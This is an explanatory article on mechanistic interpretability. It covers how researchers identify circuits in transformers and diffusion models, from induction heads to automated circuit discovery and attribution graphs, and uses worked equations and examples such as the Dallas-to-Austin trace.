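# Macro-circuits for reasoning and style in generative models: how large-scale mechanisms are identified

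## What is a circuit, and what makes one large-scale?

A generative model is a neural network trained on many examples to produce text, images or other data. Training adjusts up to billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the resulting procedures by hand, so researchers have to work out what they are. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to do this. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering source code from a compiled program.

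These researchers most often look for a circuit, which is a set of model parts and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour. The idea comes from work on vision models in *Zoom In* (2020), which argued that the connections between neurons contain algorithms a person can understand. Many of the best-known circuits perform small tasks, such as continuing a phrase that has already occurred once. A macro-circuit is a circuit for a broader ability that has an everyday name, such as working through a problem in several steps or painting in watercolour.

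### How the models compute

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table. This vector enters the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Writing h for the vectors in the stream, and leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express a layer as two additions:

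h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final vector at any position is the starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added, so a researcher can separate the sum and examine how much one part contributed. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

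The attention part consists of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. For position i, a head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i, and then adds this to the stream at i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the stream's vector at position j, and V and O are learned matrices. The weights depend on the dot product of a query, Q xᵢ, and a key, K xⱼ, with a larger product giving position j more weight. Elhage and colleagues point out that Q and K determine where the information comes from, separately from V and O, which determine which information moves and in what form it arrives.

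An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the stream's size. All layers share one stream, so a part in layer 3 can feed a part in layer 40 directly, but the stream also gets crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer whose MLPs each have four neurons per stream dimension, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

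Diffusion models, which many image generators use, work by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to real images at many strengths, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and runs a series of denoising steps, often tens of them. In each step, the network predicts the noise and the software subtracts part of it. Early steps tend to settle the layout, and later ones the fine texture. A text prompt usually enters at every step, through attention layers that link regions of the image to words. Because the same network runs at every step, a mechanism has a location in time as well as in the layers. For example, an attention head that matters at the fifth step may do very little at the fortieth.

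### Neurons, features and directions

Trying to understand a network by writing down what makes each neuron active works badly, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things and no short label fits them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

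The usual explanation is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) defines as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A feature here is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that stands for one recognisable thing. An n-dimensional space has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses to explain why superposition works. Features that overlap slightly interfere with each other, but the interference does little harm when they are seldom active together. The review illustrates this with a toy network that must compress five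 features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network stores more of the features when they are rarer.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the features did not outnumber the neurons, so polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition.

If features are directions, one has to find the directions, and the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It takes an activation h and computes

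z = ReLU(W h + b), then ĥ = D z

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is several times longer than h. Each column of D is one feature direction, and the matching entry of z gives how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets their relative weight. Developers also hold the columns of D to length one. Otherwise the network could reduce the second term without using fewer features, by shrinking every entry of z and scaling up D to compensate. After training, a person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

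*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse coding to a one-layer transformer. It extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Researchers still disagree about whether such features are the model's own basic units. A related tool, the transcoder, applies the same sparse coding to how an MLP transforms its input.

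Directions are also useful for intervening. A steering vector is a direction v added to a model's activations to push the output towards a trait or behaviour:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Researchers commonly compute v by averaging the activations on texts that have the trait and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. If adding v makes the output more formal, then v has a causal effect on formality, but this doesn't show that v is the only structure involved. Barez and colleagues warn that other structures may carry refusal, for example, even though a single direction in the residual stream can increase or decrease a model's refusals. Identifying the circuit also requires finding which parts of the model normally write that direction into the stream and which parts respond to it, and the effect of adding v doesn't show either.

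### The induction circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The graph's nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the flows of information between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the two usual tests. Removing the circuit should damage the behaviour (necessity), and the circuit alone should reproduce it (sufficiency). Researchers run these tests by ablation, which removes a part's contribution, or by activation patching, which swaps in an activation from another run.

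The smallest standard example of a circuit is the induction circuit, which has two attention heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, where each letter is a token, a transformer with this circuit predicts C next because C followed A B earlier in the sequence.

The first head, in an early layer, is a previous-token head, which at every position attends mostly to the position just before. At position 3, which holds C, it copies in information about B, so the stream there now contains C's own vector plus a mark that B came just before. The second head, the induction head, is in a later layer. At position 5, the second B, its query matches that mark, so it attends to position 3, copies C from there, and raises the logit for C.

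The algebra is short. Let b and c be the vectors for B and C, and let P be the first head's combined output matrix, so that the stream at position 3 is roughly c + Pb. The induction head's score for that position is then

(Q b) · K(c + P b) = (Q b) · (K c) + (Q b) · (K P b)

Only the last term compares the current token with the token before position 3. In a trained induction head, this term is large when the two are the same, whatever the token is. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's keys, which requires two layers. The one-layer attention-only models they studied could learn that particular tokens tend to go together, but could not look up what had followed the current token the last time it appeared.

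*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a more concrete example. The name "Dursley" breaks into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared in a text, the circuit promotes "urs" after a later "Mr D".

The rule does not depend on which tokens occur, so it also works on gibberish. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current one earlier (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The paper also made a bolder proposal, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. The researchers examined 34 transformers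 during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. The evidence was causal and strong for small attention-only models but, as they acknowledged, mostly correlational for large models.

Later ablations on a narrower task fit the proposal. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), language models had to learn the structure of synthetic token sequences from context alone. Zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of it also contributed. Zeroing the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little difference.

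### Three scales

The induction circuit is also part of a larger circuit in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in 2023 to a circuit that *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites as 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

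This example contains circuits at all three scales. The macro-circuit is the multi-layer structure behind a named ability, here the full set of 26 heads that picks out the right name, though both the ability and the circuit are modest. A meso-circuit is a functional part of that structure. The previous-token and induction heads form one that detects that "John" has occurred before, which other heads use to steer the answer towards "Mary". A micro-circuit is the few units and weights that implement one operation, such as the matrices in the last term of the equation above, which test whether two tokens match. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show how compact this level can be. For a simplified transformer on a minimal task, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of possible weight settings, and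 in their experiments only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head.

Macro, meso and micro are working labels, and the field has no agreed boundaries between levels. *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (2026) applies "mesoscopic" to patterns in the size of weights across the rows and columns of a matrix, rather than to functional parts. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) treats whole circuits as microscopic detail and uses "macroscopic" for summary variables like those physicists use to describe a gas. How to divide a network into parts at all is also unsettled, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists it among the core open problems.

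Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of descriptive level as a hypothesis to test. This is sensible because, in studies they cite, the algorithm that a circuit carried out stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the heads that implemented it changed. If that holds widely, a larger-scale description could still apply when one that names individual heads no longer does, so it would be useful even where the small parts are already known.

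### Why reasoning and style are harder targets

Induction is an unusually easy test case because the behaviour takes place at one token and has one right answer, the circuit can fit in two layers, and a string of random tokens is enough to check it. Reasoning and style lack most of these advantages.

Depth is one problem, because the number of paths through a model grows exponentially with the number of layers. Even if we ignore the MLPs, information in a model with twelve heads per layer can pass through any one head in each layer or skip the layer, so two layers allow 13 × 13 = 169 paths. The twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by the standards of 2026, allow 13¹², or about 23 trillion.

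A circuit can also be large-scale because the behaviour it explains spans many tokens. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one specific token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an unsolved problem. When a model writes out a chain of thought, it outputs the result of an early step as text and then takes that text as input, so part of the mechanism lies outside the network, in the text. Quite different written steps can also lead to the same conclusion.

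Li and colleagues observe that circuit-finding tools start from a specific behaviour and return the small subgraph responsible for it. Researchers must therefore decide, before tracing, which outputs count as reasoning or as a given style, and how to score them. For induction, they can measure the logit of the expected next token. For style, it is hard to say what the circuit should produce, because no single token makes a paragraph terse and thousands of different paragraphs would count as terse. Similarly, no single pixel or denoising step gives an image a watercolour look.

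## How is a broad ability turned into something that can be traced?

To trace a broad ability such as reasoning or formal style, researchers first choose prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, contrasting prompts on which it does not, and a numerical metric of how strongly the output shows it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found this pattern in several earlier studies that traced circuits by hand. The researchers in those studies also decided how finely to divide the model, for instance into attention heads and MLPs or into single neurons, and then removed as many parts and connections as they could without losing the behaviour.

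### Prompts, contrasts and metrics

The Greater-Than task is a common stand-in for numerical reasoning. Given "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17", a model should continue with 44 or higher. In the contrasting prompt, the war starts in 1701, so almost any ending is valid. The metric is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.

Each of these choices leaves something out. Both prompts mention a war and call for a two-digit year, so the parts of the model that recognise this have much the same activations in both cases. A search that compares the two will miss those parts, even if the model needs them for the task. The metric also has a gap, because a model that always answered 99 would score well without comparing anything. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude this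 shortcut by counting only endings more than ten years before or after the start. But under their formula, 99 still gets the top score for any start year below 89. The task is also just one comparison with a one-token answer, which is a small part of what people mean by reasoning.

A researcher could apply the same method to formal style. The prompts might be pairs such as "Dear Sir, our shop sells toys for" and "Hey mate, our shop sells toys for", and the metric could be the logit of "children" minus the logit of "kids". With many such pairs, this would measure whether the model picks the more formal of two synonyms, but it would miss sentence length, contractions, hedging and everything else that makes a letter formal. The contrast is also narrow, so an attention head that merely responds to "Dear Sir" would count as part of the formality circuit. The researcher would notice the mistake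 only after trying prompts that signal formality in other ways.

Researchers can make the contrast by swapping a few tokens, as in the examples above, or by adding random noise to the vectors of the important tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports the effect of noise on the name task from the previous section, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Noise on the second "John" reduced the average probability of the right name from 0.481 to 0.129. Swapping tokens has the advantage that the altered prompt is still ordinary text with a definite answer of its own.

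Other researchers use no contrasting prompt and set activations to zero or to their average. Haider and colleagues object that this puts the model in a state it never normally enters, so a search may find a workaround instead of the mechanism the model actually uses. The concern is reasonable, but zeros worked better when Conmy and colleagues tested their search on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the right circuit is certain. The search recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with activations from contrasting inputs.

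The metric also affects which parts a search finds. The name circuit contains some heads that lower the score of the correct answer. When Conmy and colleagues searched for parts that support a high logit difference between the two names, they did not find these heads.

### Patching parts and connections

Once the prompts and metric are fixed, the basic experiment is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the contrasting ("corrupted") prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the original ("clean") prompt x while overwriting the activations of some part S with the saved ones. Each run is called a forward pass. If M is the metric and h̃ the saved activation, the effect of S is

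effect(S) = M(x) − M(x, with S ← h̃)

For example, if the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 0.5, the effect is 2.5. This is causal evidence that S matters for the prompt, but it does not show which later parts use S's output.

Path patching answers that by changing a single connection, or edge. Part j receives the corrupted output of part i, while every other part still receives the clean one:

effect(i → j) = M(x) − M(x, with i → j ← h̃)

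Because the residual stream is a sum, the software can subtract component i's clean output from what component j reads and add i's corrupted output in its place, without changing the stream for any other component.

These models have too many edges to patch by hand. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) count 32,491 edges between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small, and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters.

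### Pruning edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole graph G and works backwards from the output. At each part, it takes the incoming edges in turn and replaces what each one carries with the corrupted activation. It then measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If H is the graph that remains so far, ACDC deletes an edge for good when

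D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the known circuit. This is good evidence that ACDC finds real connections, although Conmy and colleagues note that the hand-made circuits probably contain some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones.

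ACDC never restores an edge it has deleted, so its result depends on the order in which it tests them. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either would be enough. ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, because the other is still there, and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit shows one route when the model has two. The algorithm is also slow because it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of parts.

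### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching replaces these tens of thousands of runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of corrupting an edge as

effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupted)

The gradient ∂M/∂h is the rate at which the metric changes when the edge's activation h changes slightly. Suppose the gradient is 0.4, the clean activation is 2.0 and the corrupted activation is 0.5. Corrupting this edge should then lower the metric by an estimated 0.4 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.6. Real activations are vectors, so the calculation adds up these products over all their entries.

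Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted activations of every edge, and one backward pass, also used in training, gives all the gradients. Each pair of prompts therefore takes three passes, however many edges the model has. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top ones, up to the number chosen for the circuit.

The estimate assumes that the metric changes at the same rate all the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one. In the example, if the metric stopped changing once the activation had fallen to 1.5, the true effect would be only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the metric is instead flat near the clean activation and drops steeply further on, the gradient is close to zero and an important edge gets a low score. KL divergence is an extreme case because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.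 Edge attribution therefore needs another metric, such as a logit difference.

Syed and colleagues measured these errors on a four-layer transformer that fills in parameter names in the documentation of Python code. The estimated and true effects correlated weakly (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about double the true effects. Even so, edge attribution recovered circuits previously found by hand better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks they compared. It can do this despite the errors because it only has to rank the right edges near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend using edge attribution to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better on the Python task than edge attribution alone.

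A popular refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. In the example, the average over the whole distance is about 0.13, and 0.13 × 1.5 gives the correct 0.2. EAP-IG still scores each edge as if it were the only one to change, so two edges that back each other up can both get low scores even though the behaviour fails when both are removed.

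### Learning what to remove

Instead of testing edges separately, one can adjust all of them together. Each part or connection gets a mask m between 0 and 1, which blends its two activations:

h = m · h_clean + (1 − m) · h_corrupted

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, then adjusts the masks while the model's own weights stay fixed. Haider and colleagues minimise

(1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ · L_size

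L_faith is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the circuit. L_task is a penalty that applies unless the correct answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a set margin. L_size grows with the number of masks that stay open, and λ sets how strongly small circuits are favored. At the end, the software rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

The choice of what to mask determines what a search can remove. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) points out that masks on single weights cannot remove a component unless they switch off every weight in it. Masks on whole heads cannot cut some of a head's connections and keep the rest. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) put the masks on the edges, which are the connections between components. This method exactly recovered the known circuits of two compiled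 models, and its developers also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times larger than the models usually used in automated searches.

Haider and colleagues learn masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, attention heads and single neurons at the same time. Removing a block also removes everything inside it. On the name task, their search removed half of GPT-2's MLP blocks, 76% of its heads and most of its MLP neurons, and the remaining circuit still ranked the right name higher on 96% of prompts. Edge pruning kept every MLP block, but its predictions stayed closer to the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for the multi-level masks. Masks on parts also don't show which of the surviving parts pass information to each other.

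The choice of parts can change what the mechanism looks like. The hand-traced name circuit is a list of attention heads. Haider and colleagues describe the computation for the same task as done mostly by MLPs. In the circuit they found, several layers keep much of their MLPs and lose all their attention.

Their measurements on GPT-2 also show how the costs compare in practice. DiscoGP, the method from *Sheaf Discovery*, masks both weights and edges.

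| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 21 | 72.8 |
| Multi-granular masks | 350 | 6.3 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 | 33.4 |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 | 17.6 |

Edge attribution needed so much memory here partly because the software loaded the whole dataset as one batch, which the method doesn't require. The multi-granular masks use little memory, so Haider and colleagues could run them on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB graphics processor. Barez and colleagues caution that learned masks depend on random starting values and on training settings such as the learning rate. Haider and colleagues got highly consistent circuits in five runs on Llama 3.2-1B with different random seeds, which answers part of that concern for one small model.

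### Circuits for a task and circuits for a prompt

Researchers developed most of these methods to find one circuit for a whole task, so the methods average scores over a dataset. Averaging removes noise from individual prompts, but it can also make different mechanisms look like one.

This seems to have happened with the name task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For every head that attends from one token to another, their method splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier parts of the model, then splits each contribution along the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to. It removes the most influential pieces until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that wrote those pieces. The method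 needs a single forward pass and no contrasting prompt.

The circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 Small they depended strongly on the order of the two names, and in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, on smaller changes in wording. The heads also received different signals in different clusters, so the model identified the right name in different ways. If a task as narrow as this has several mechanisms, a single circuit for "reasoning" is likely to be an average over many. The method explains why heads attend where they do but is less informative about what the MLPs compute.

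Wu and Barez went beyond template sentences to ordinary exam questions. Their main test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The metric L was the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. To grade a circuit C for a question q, with q′ as the corrupted version and M now standing for the full model, they used

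score = 1 − min( |L(M, q) − L(C, q)| / |L(M, q) − L(M, q′)| , 1 )

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's result. A score of 0.6 means it differs from that result by 40% of the gap between the model's results on the clean and corrupted questions.

EAP-IG, the standard method, failed badly on single questions. On astronomy questions, it had to keep about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's total, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the neglect of interactions between edges, which matter more when there is no dataset to average over.

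To fix this, they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, scored the edges separately on the original and on each paraphrase, and built ten circuits. They then tested all ten on the original question and kept the best. With 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total, the chosen circuits scored 0.6 on average. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to reach the same score. Averaging the ten sets of scores instead of choosing the best circuit did not help.

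The best of ten attempts will look good partly by luck, because a circuit could produce the right answer by coincidence and picking by score would favour it. Wu and Barez examined this in GPT-2 Small. For one prompt from the name task, 66 of the 500 edges appeared in every circuit they compared, including one built from 1,000 prompts. That suggests a common core, but most of the edges varied. Their better evidence comes from 32 prompts where the model strongly favoured a gendered pronoun. They switched off gender-related features in the best-scoring and worst-scoring circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst, so the score tracks something useful about the mechanism.

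These results show that a small part of a model can account for much of its answer to a complicated question. However, the answer is a single letter, and the circuit applies only to that question.

### Why no search can promise the smallest circuit

All these methods look for a small circuit, but none guarantees finding the smallest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that this is a limit of the problem itself. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ sets of neurons, so testing them all is infeasible even for n = 300.

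Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for a single known input. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The team constructed networks in which finding a small circuit would mean solving a problem already known to be hard. If the circuit must work on all possible inputs, the problem falls in a class that researchers believe is even harder. The problem remains hard even if the network's depth is limited or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

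The proofs concern circuits made of single neurons in MLPs. They are relevant to neuron-level searches in transformers, which contain MLPs, but do not directly cover graphs of heads and blocks. The proofs also address only the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes small circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

A more modest but achievable goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, but may also contain any number of superfluous ones. One way to find such a circuit is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC works reasonably well because it is suited to this easier problem, and that this also explains why its circuits can be bloated or fail on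 new inputs.

For large behaviours, the size of a circuit is therefore limited evidence of how diffuse the mechanism is. When a search returns half the model, the mechanism may be that diffuse, or the search may have missed a compact circuit. The search missed a compact circuit for Wu and Barez's exam questions, where one method returned 51.7% of the edges and another returned 1.3%. A circuit that works on a few hundred prompts for formal style may also fail on formal writing that the prompts did not cover.

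In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) expect that a circuit search on a task as broad as next-token prediction may mark the entire model as important. They propose instead finding and studying a simpler model or task that uses the same algorithm. To test whether two models use the same algorithm, they make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. The models count as equivalent if the internal representations of one model's variants resemble each other no more than they resemble those of the other model's variants.

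On the name task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two, where 1 means indistinguishable. Within Pythia, the 160-million-parameter model could therefore substitute for one with 2.8 billion. Sun and Toneva also compared tasks within GPT-2. The model's representations for identifying parts of speech were more similar to those for predicting closing brackets or sentence-ending punctuation than to those for predicting tokens in general. For articles and prepositions, the similarity was no greater than average.

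## How does an attribution graph follow a behaviour through the layers?

A circuit of attention heads and MLPs shows which parts of a model matter for an answer, but not what information passes between them. An attribution graph supplies some of that information by showing, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

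Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. Either way, the output is the same, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

### Replacing the MLPs

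A sparse autoencoder can list the features present before and after an MLP. It can't show how the MLP turned one list into the other, because thousands of nonlinear neurons lie in between. A transcoder imitates the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y using a few active features:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x), then ŷ = W_dec a

JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore compare one feature's decoder vector with a later feature's encoder vector without analysing any neurons.

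Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is then a sum over all features up to that layer:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

The training objective resembles a sparse autoencoder's, added up over all layers.

The cross-layer design shortens the graphs because models often repeat or amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary one-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced this path with features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the model may actually go through some of the missing steps.

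Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Their largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. In a test on a small 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is unreliable for explaining any particular answer. Its errors also build up, since each layer receives the flawed output of the layers before it.

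### Making the copy exact for one prompt

To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it, at every layer and token position. They then add these differences back as constants, called error terms. They also fix the attention weights and the denominators used to normalise (rescale) the residual stream at their values from the original run.

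The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This match is no evidence that the transcoder's features are right, because it would hold even if they reconstructed nothing. The error terms would then contain the whole output of every MLP. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge further away.

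Researchers fix attention and normalisation so that everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. The only nonlinear operation left is each feature's own threshold.

### Adding up the influences

The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

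influence(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the source's activation on this prompt and w is the strength of the connection. In full,

w(s → t) = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ eₜ

Here d_{s,ℓ} is the vector that the source adds at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target. The matrix J_ℓ combines all the linear routes from source to target, whether they run straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. Each head's contribution depends on its fixed attention weight.

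Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A second source contributes −0.3 and an error term 0.1, so the Texas feature's input is

1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0

If the Texas feature's threshold is 0.5, the feature is active with a strength of 1.0. Setting the Dallas feature to zero would reduce the Texas feature's input to −0.2 and switch it off. Its activation would fall by 1.0, less than the edge weight of 1.2, because activations cannot go below zero. An edge weight is one part of a sum, so it can differ from the effect of removing the source.

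Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The software takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescales them to add up to 1. In the example, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. If the Texas feature in turn supplies half the input to the "Austin" logit, the Dallas feature has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 on the answer by this path. With N as the matrix of all rescaled edges, the total influence over paths of every length is

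B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and then, in the graph that remains, the edges that account for about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, and other researchers choose slightly different ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, uses 80% and 95%.

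### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues interpreted the graph for the Dallas prompt by labelling each feature based on the texts that activate it, then grouping features with the same role. Several features relate to Texas in general, including one that activates on text about the state's law and government. Another activates on landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it in the "say Austin" group because its main effect here is to raise the logit of "Austin".

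The graph contains the two-step route. The Dallas features activate the Texas features, with a small contribution from features for the word "state". Features for "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, this group and the Texas features raise the logit of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features.

The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut, perhaps a learned association between the two cities. A late feature in the graph suppresses "Austin" in contexts where it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect, but are not sure, that such features regulate the model's confidence.

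The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself, setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. The results fit the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, but had little effect on the features that promote capitals in general. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those general features and left the Texas features mostly unchanged.

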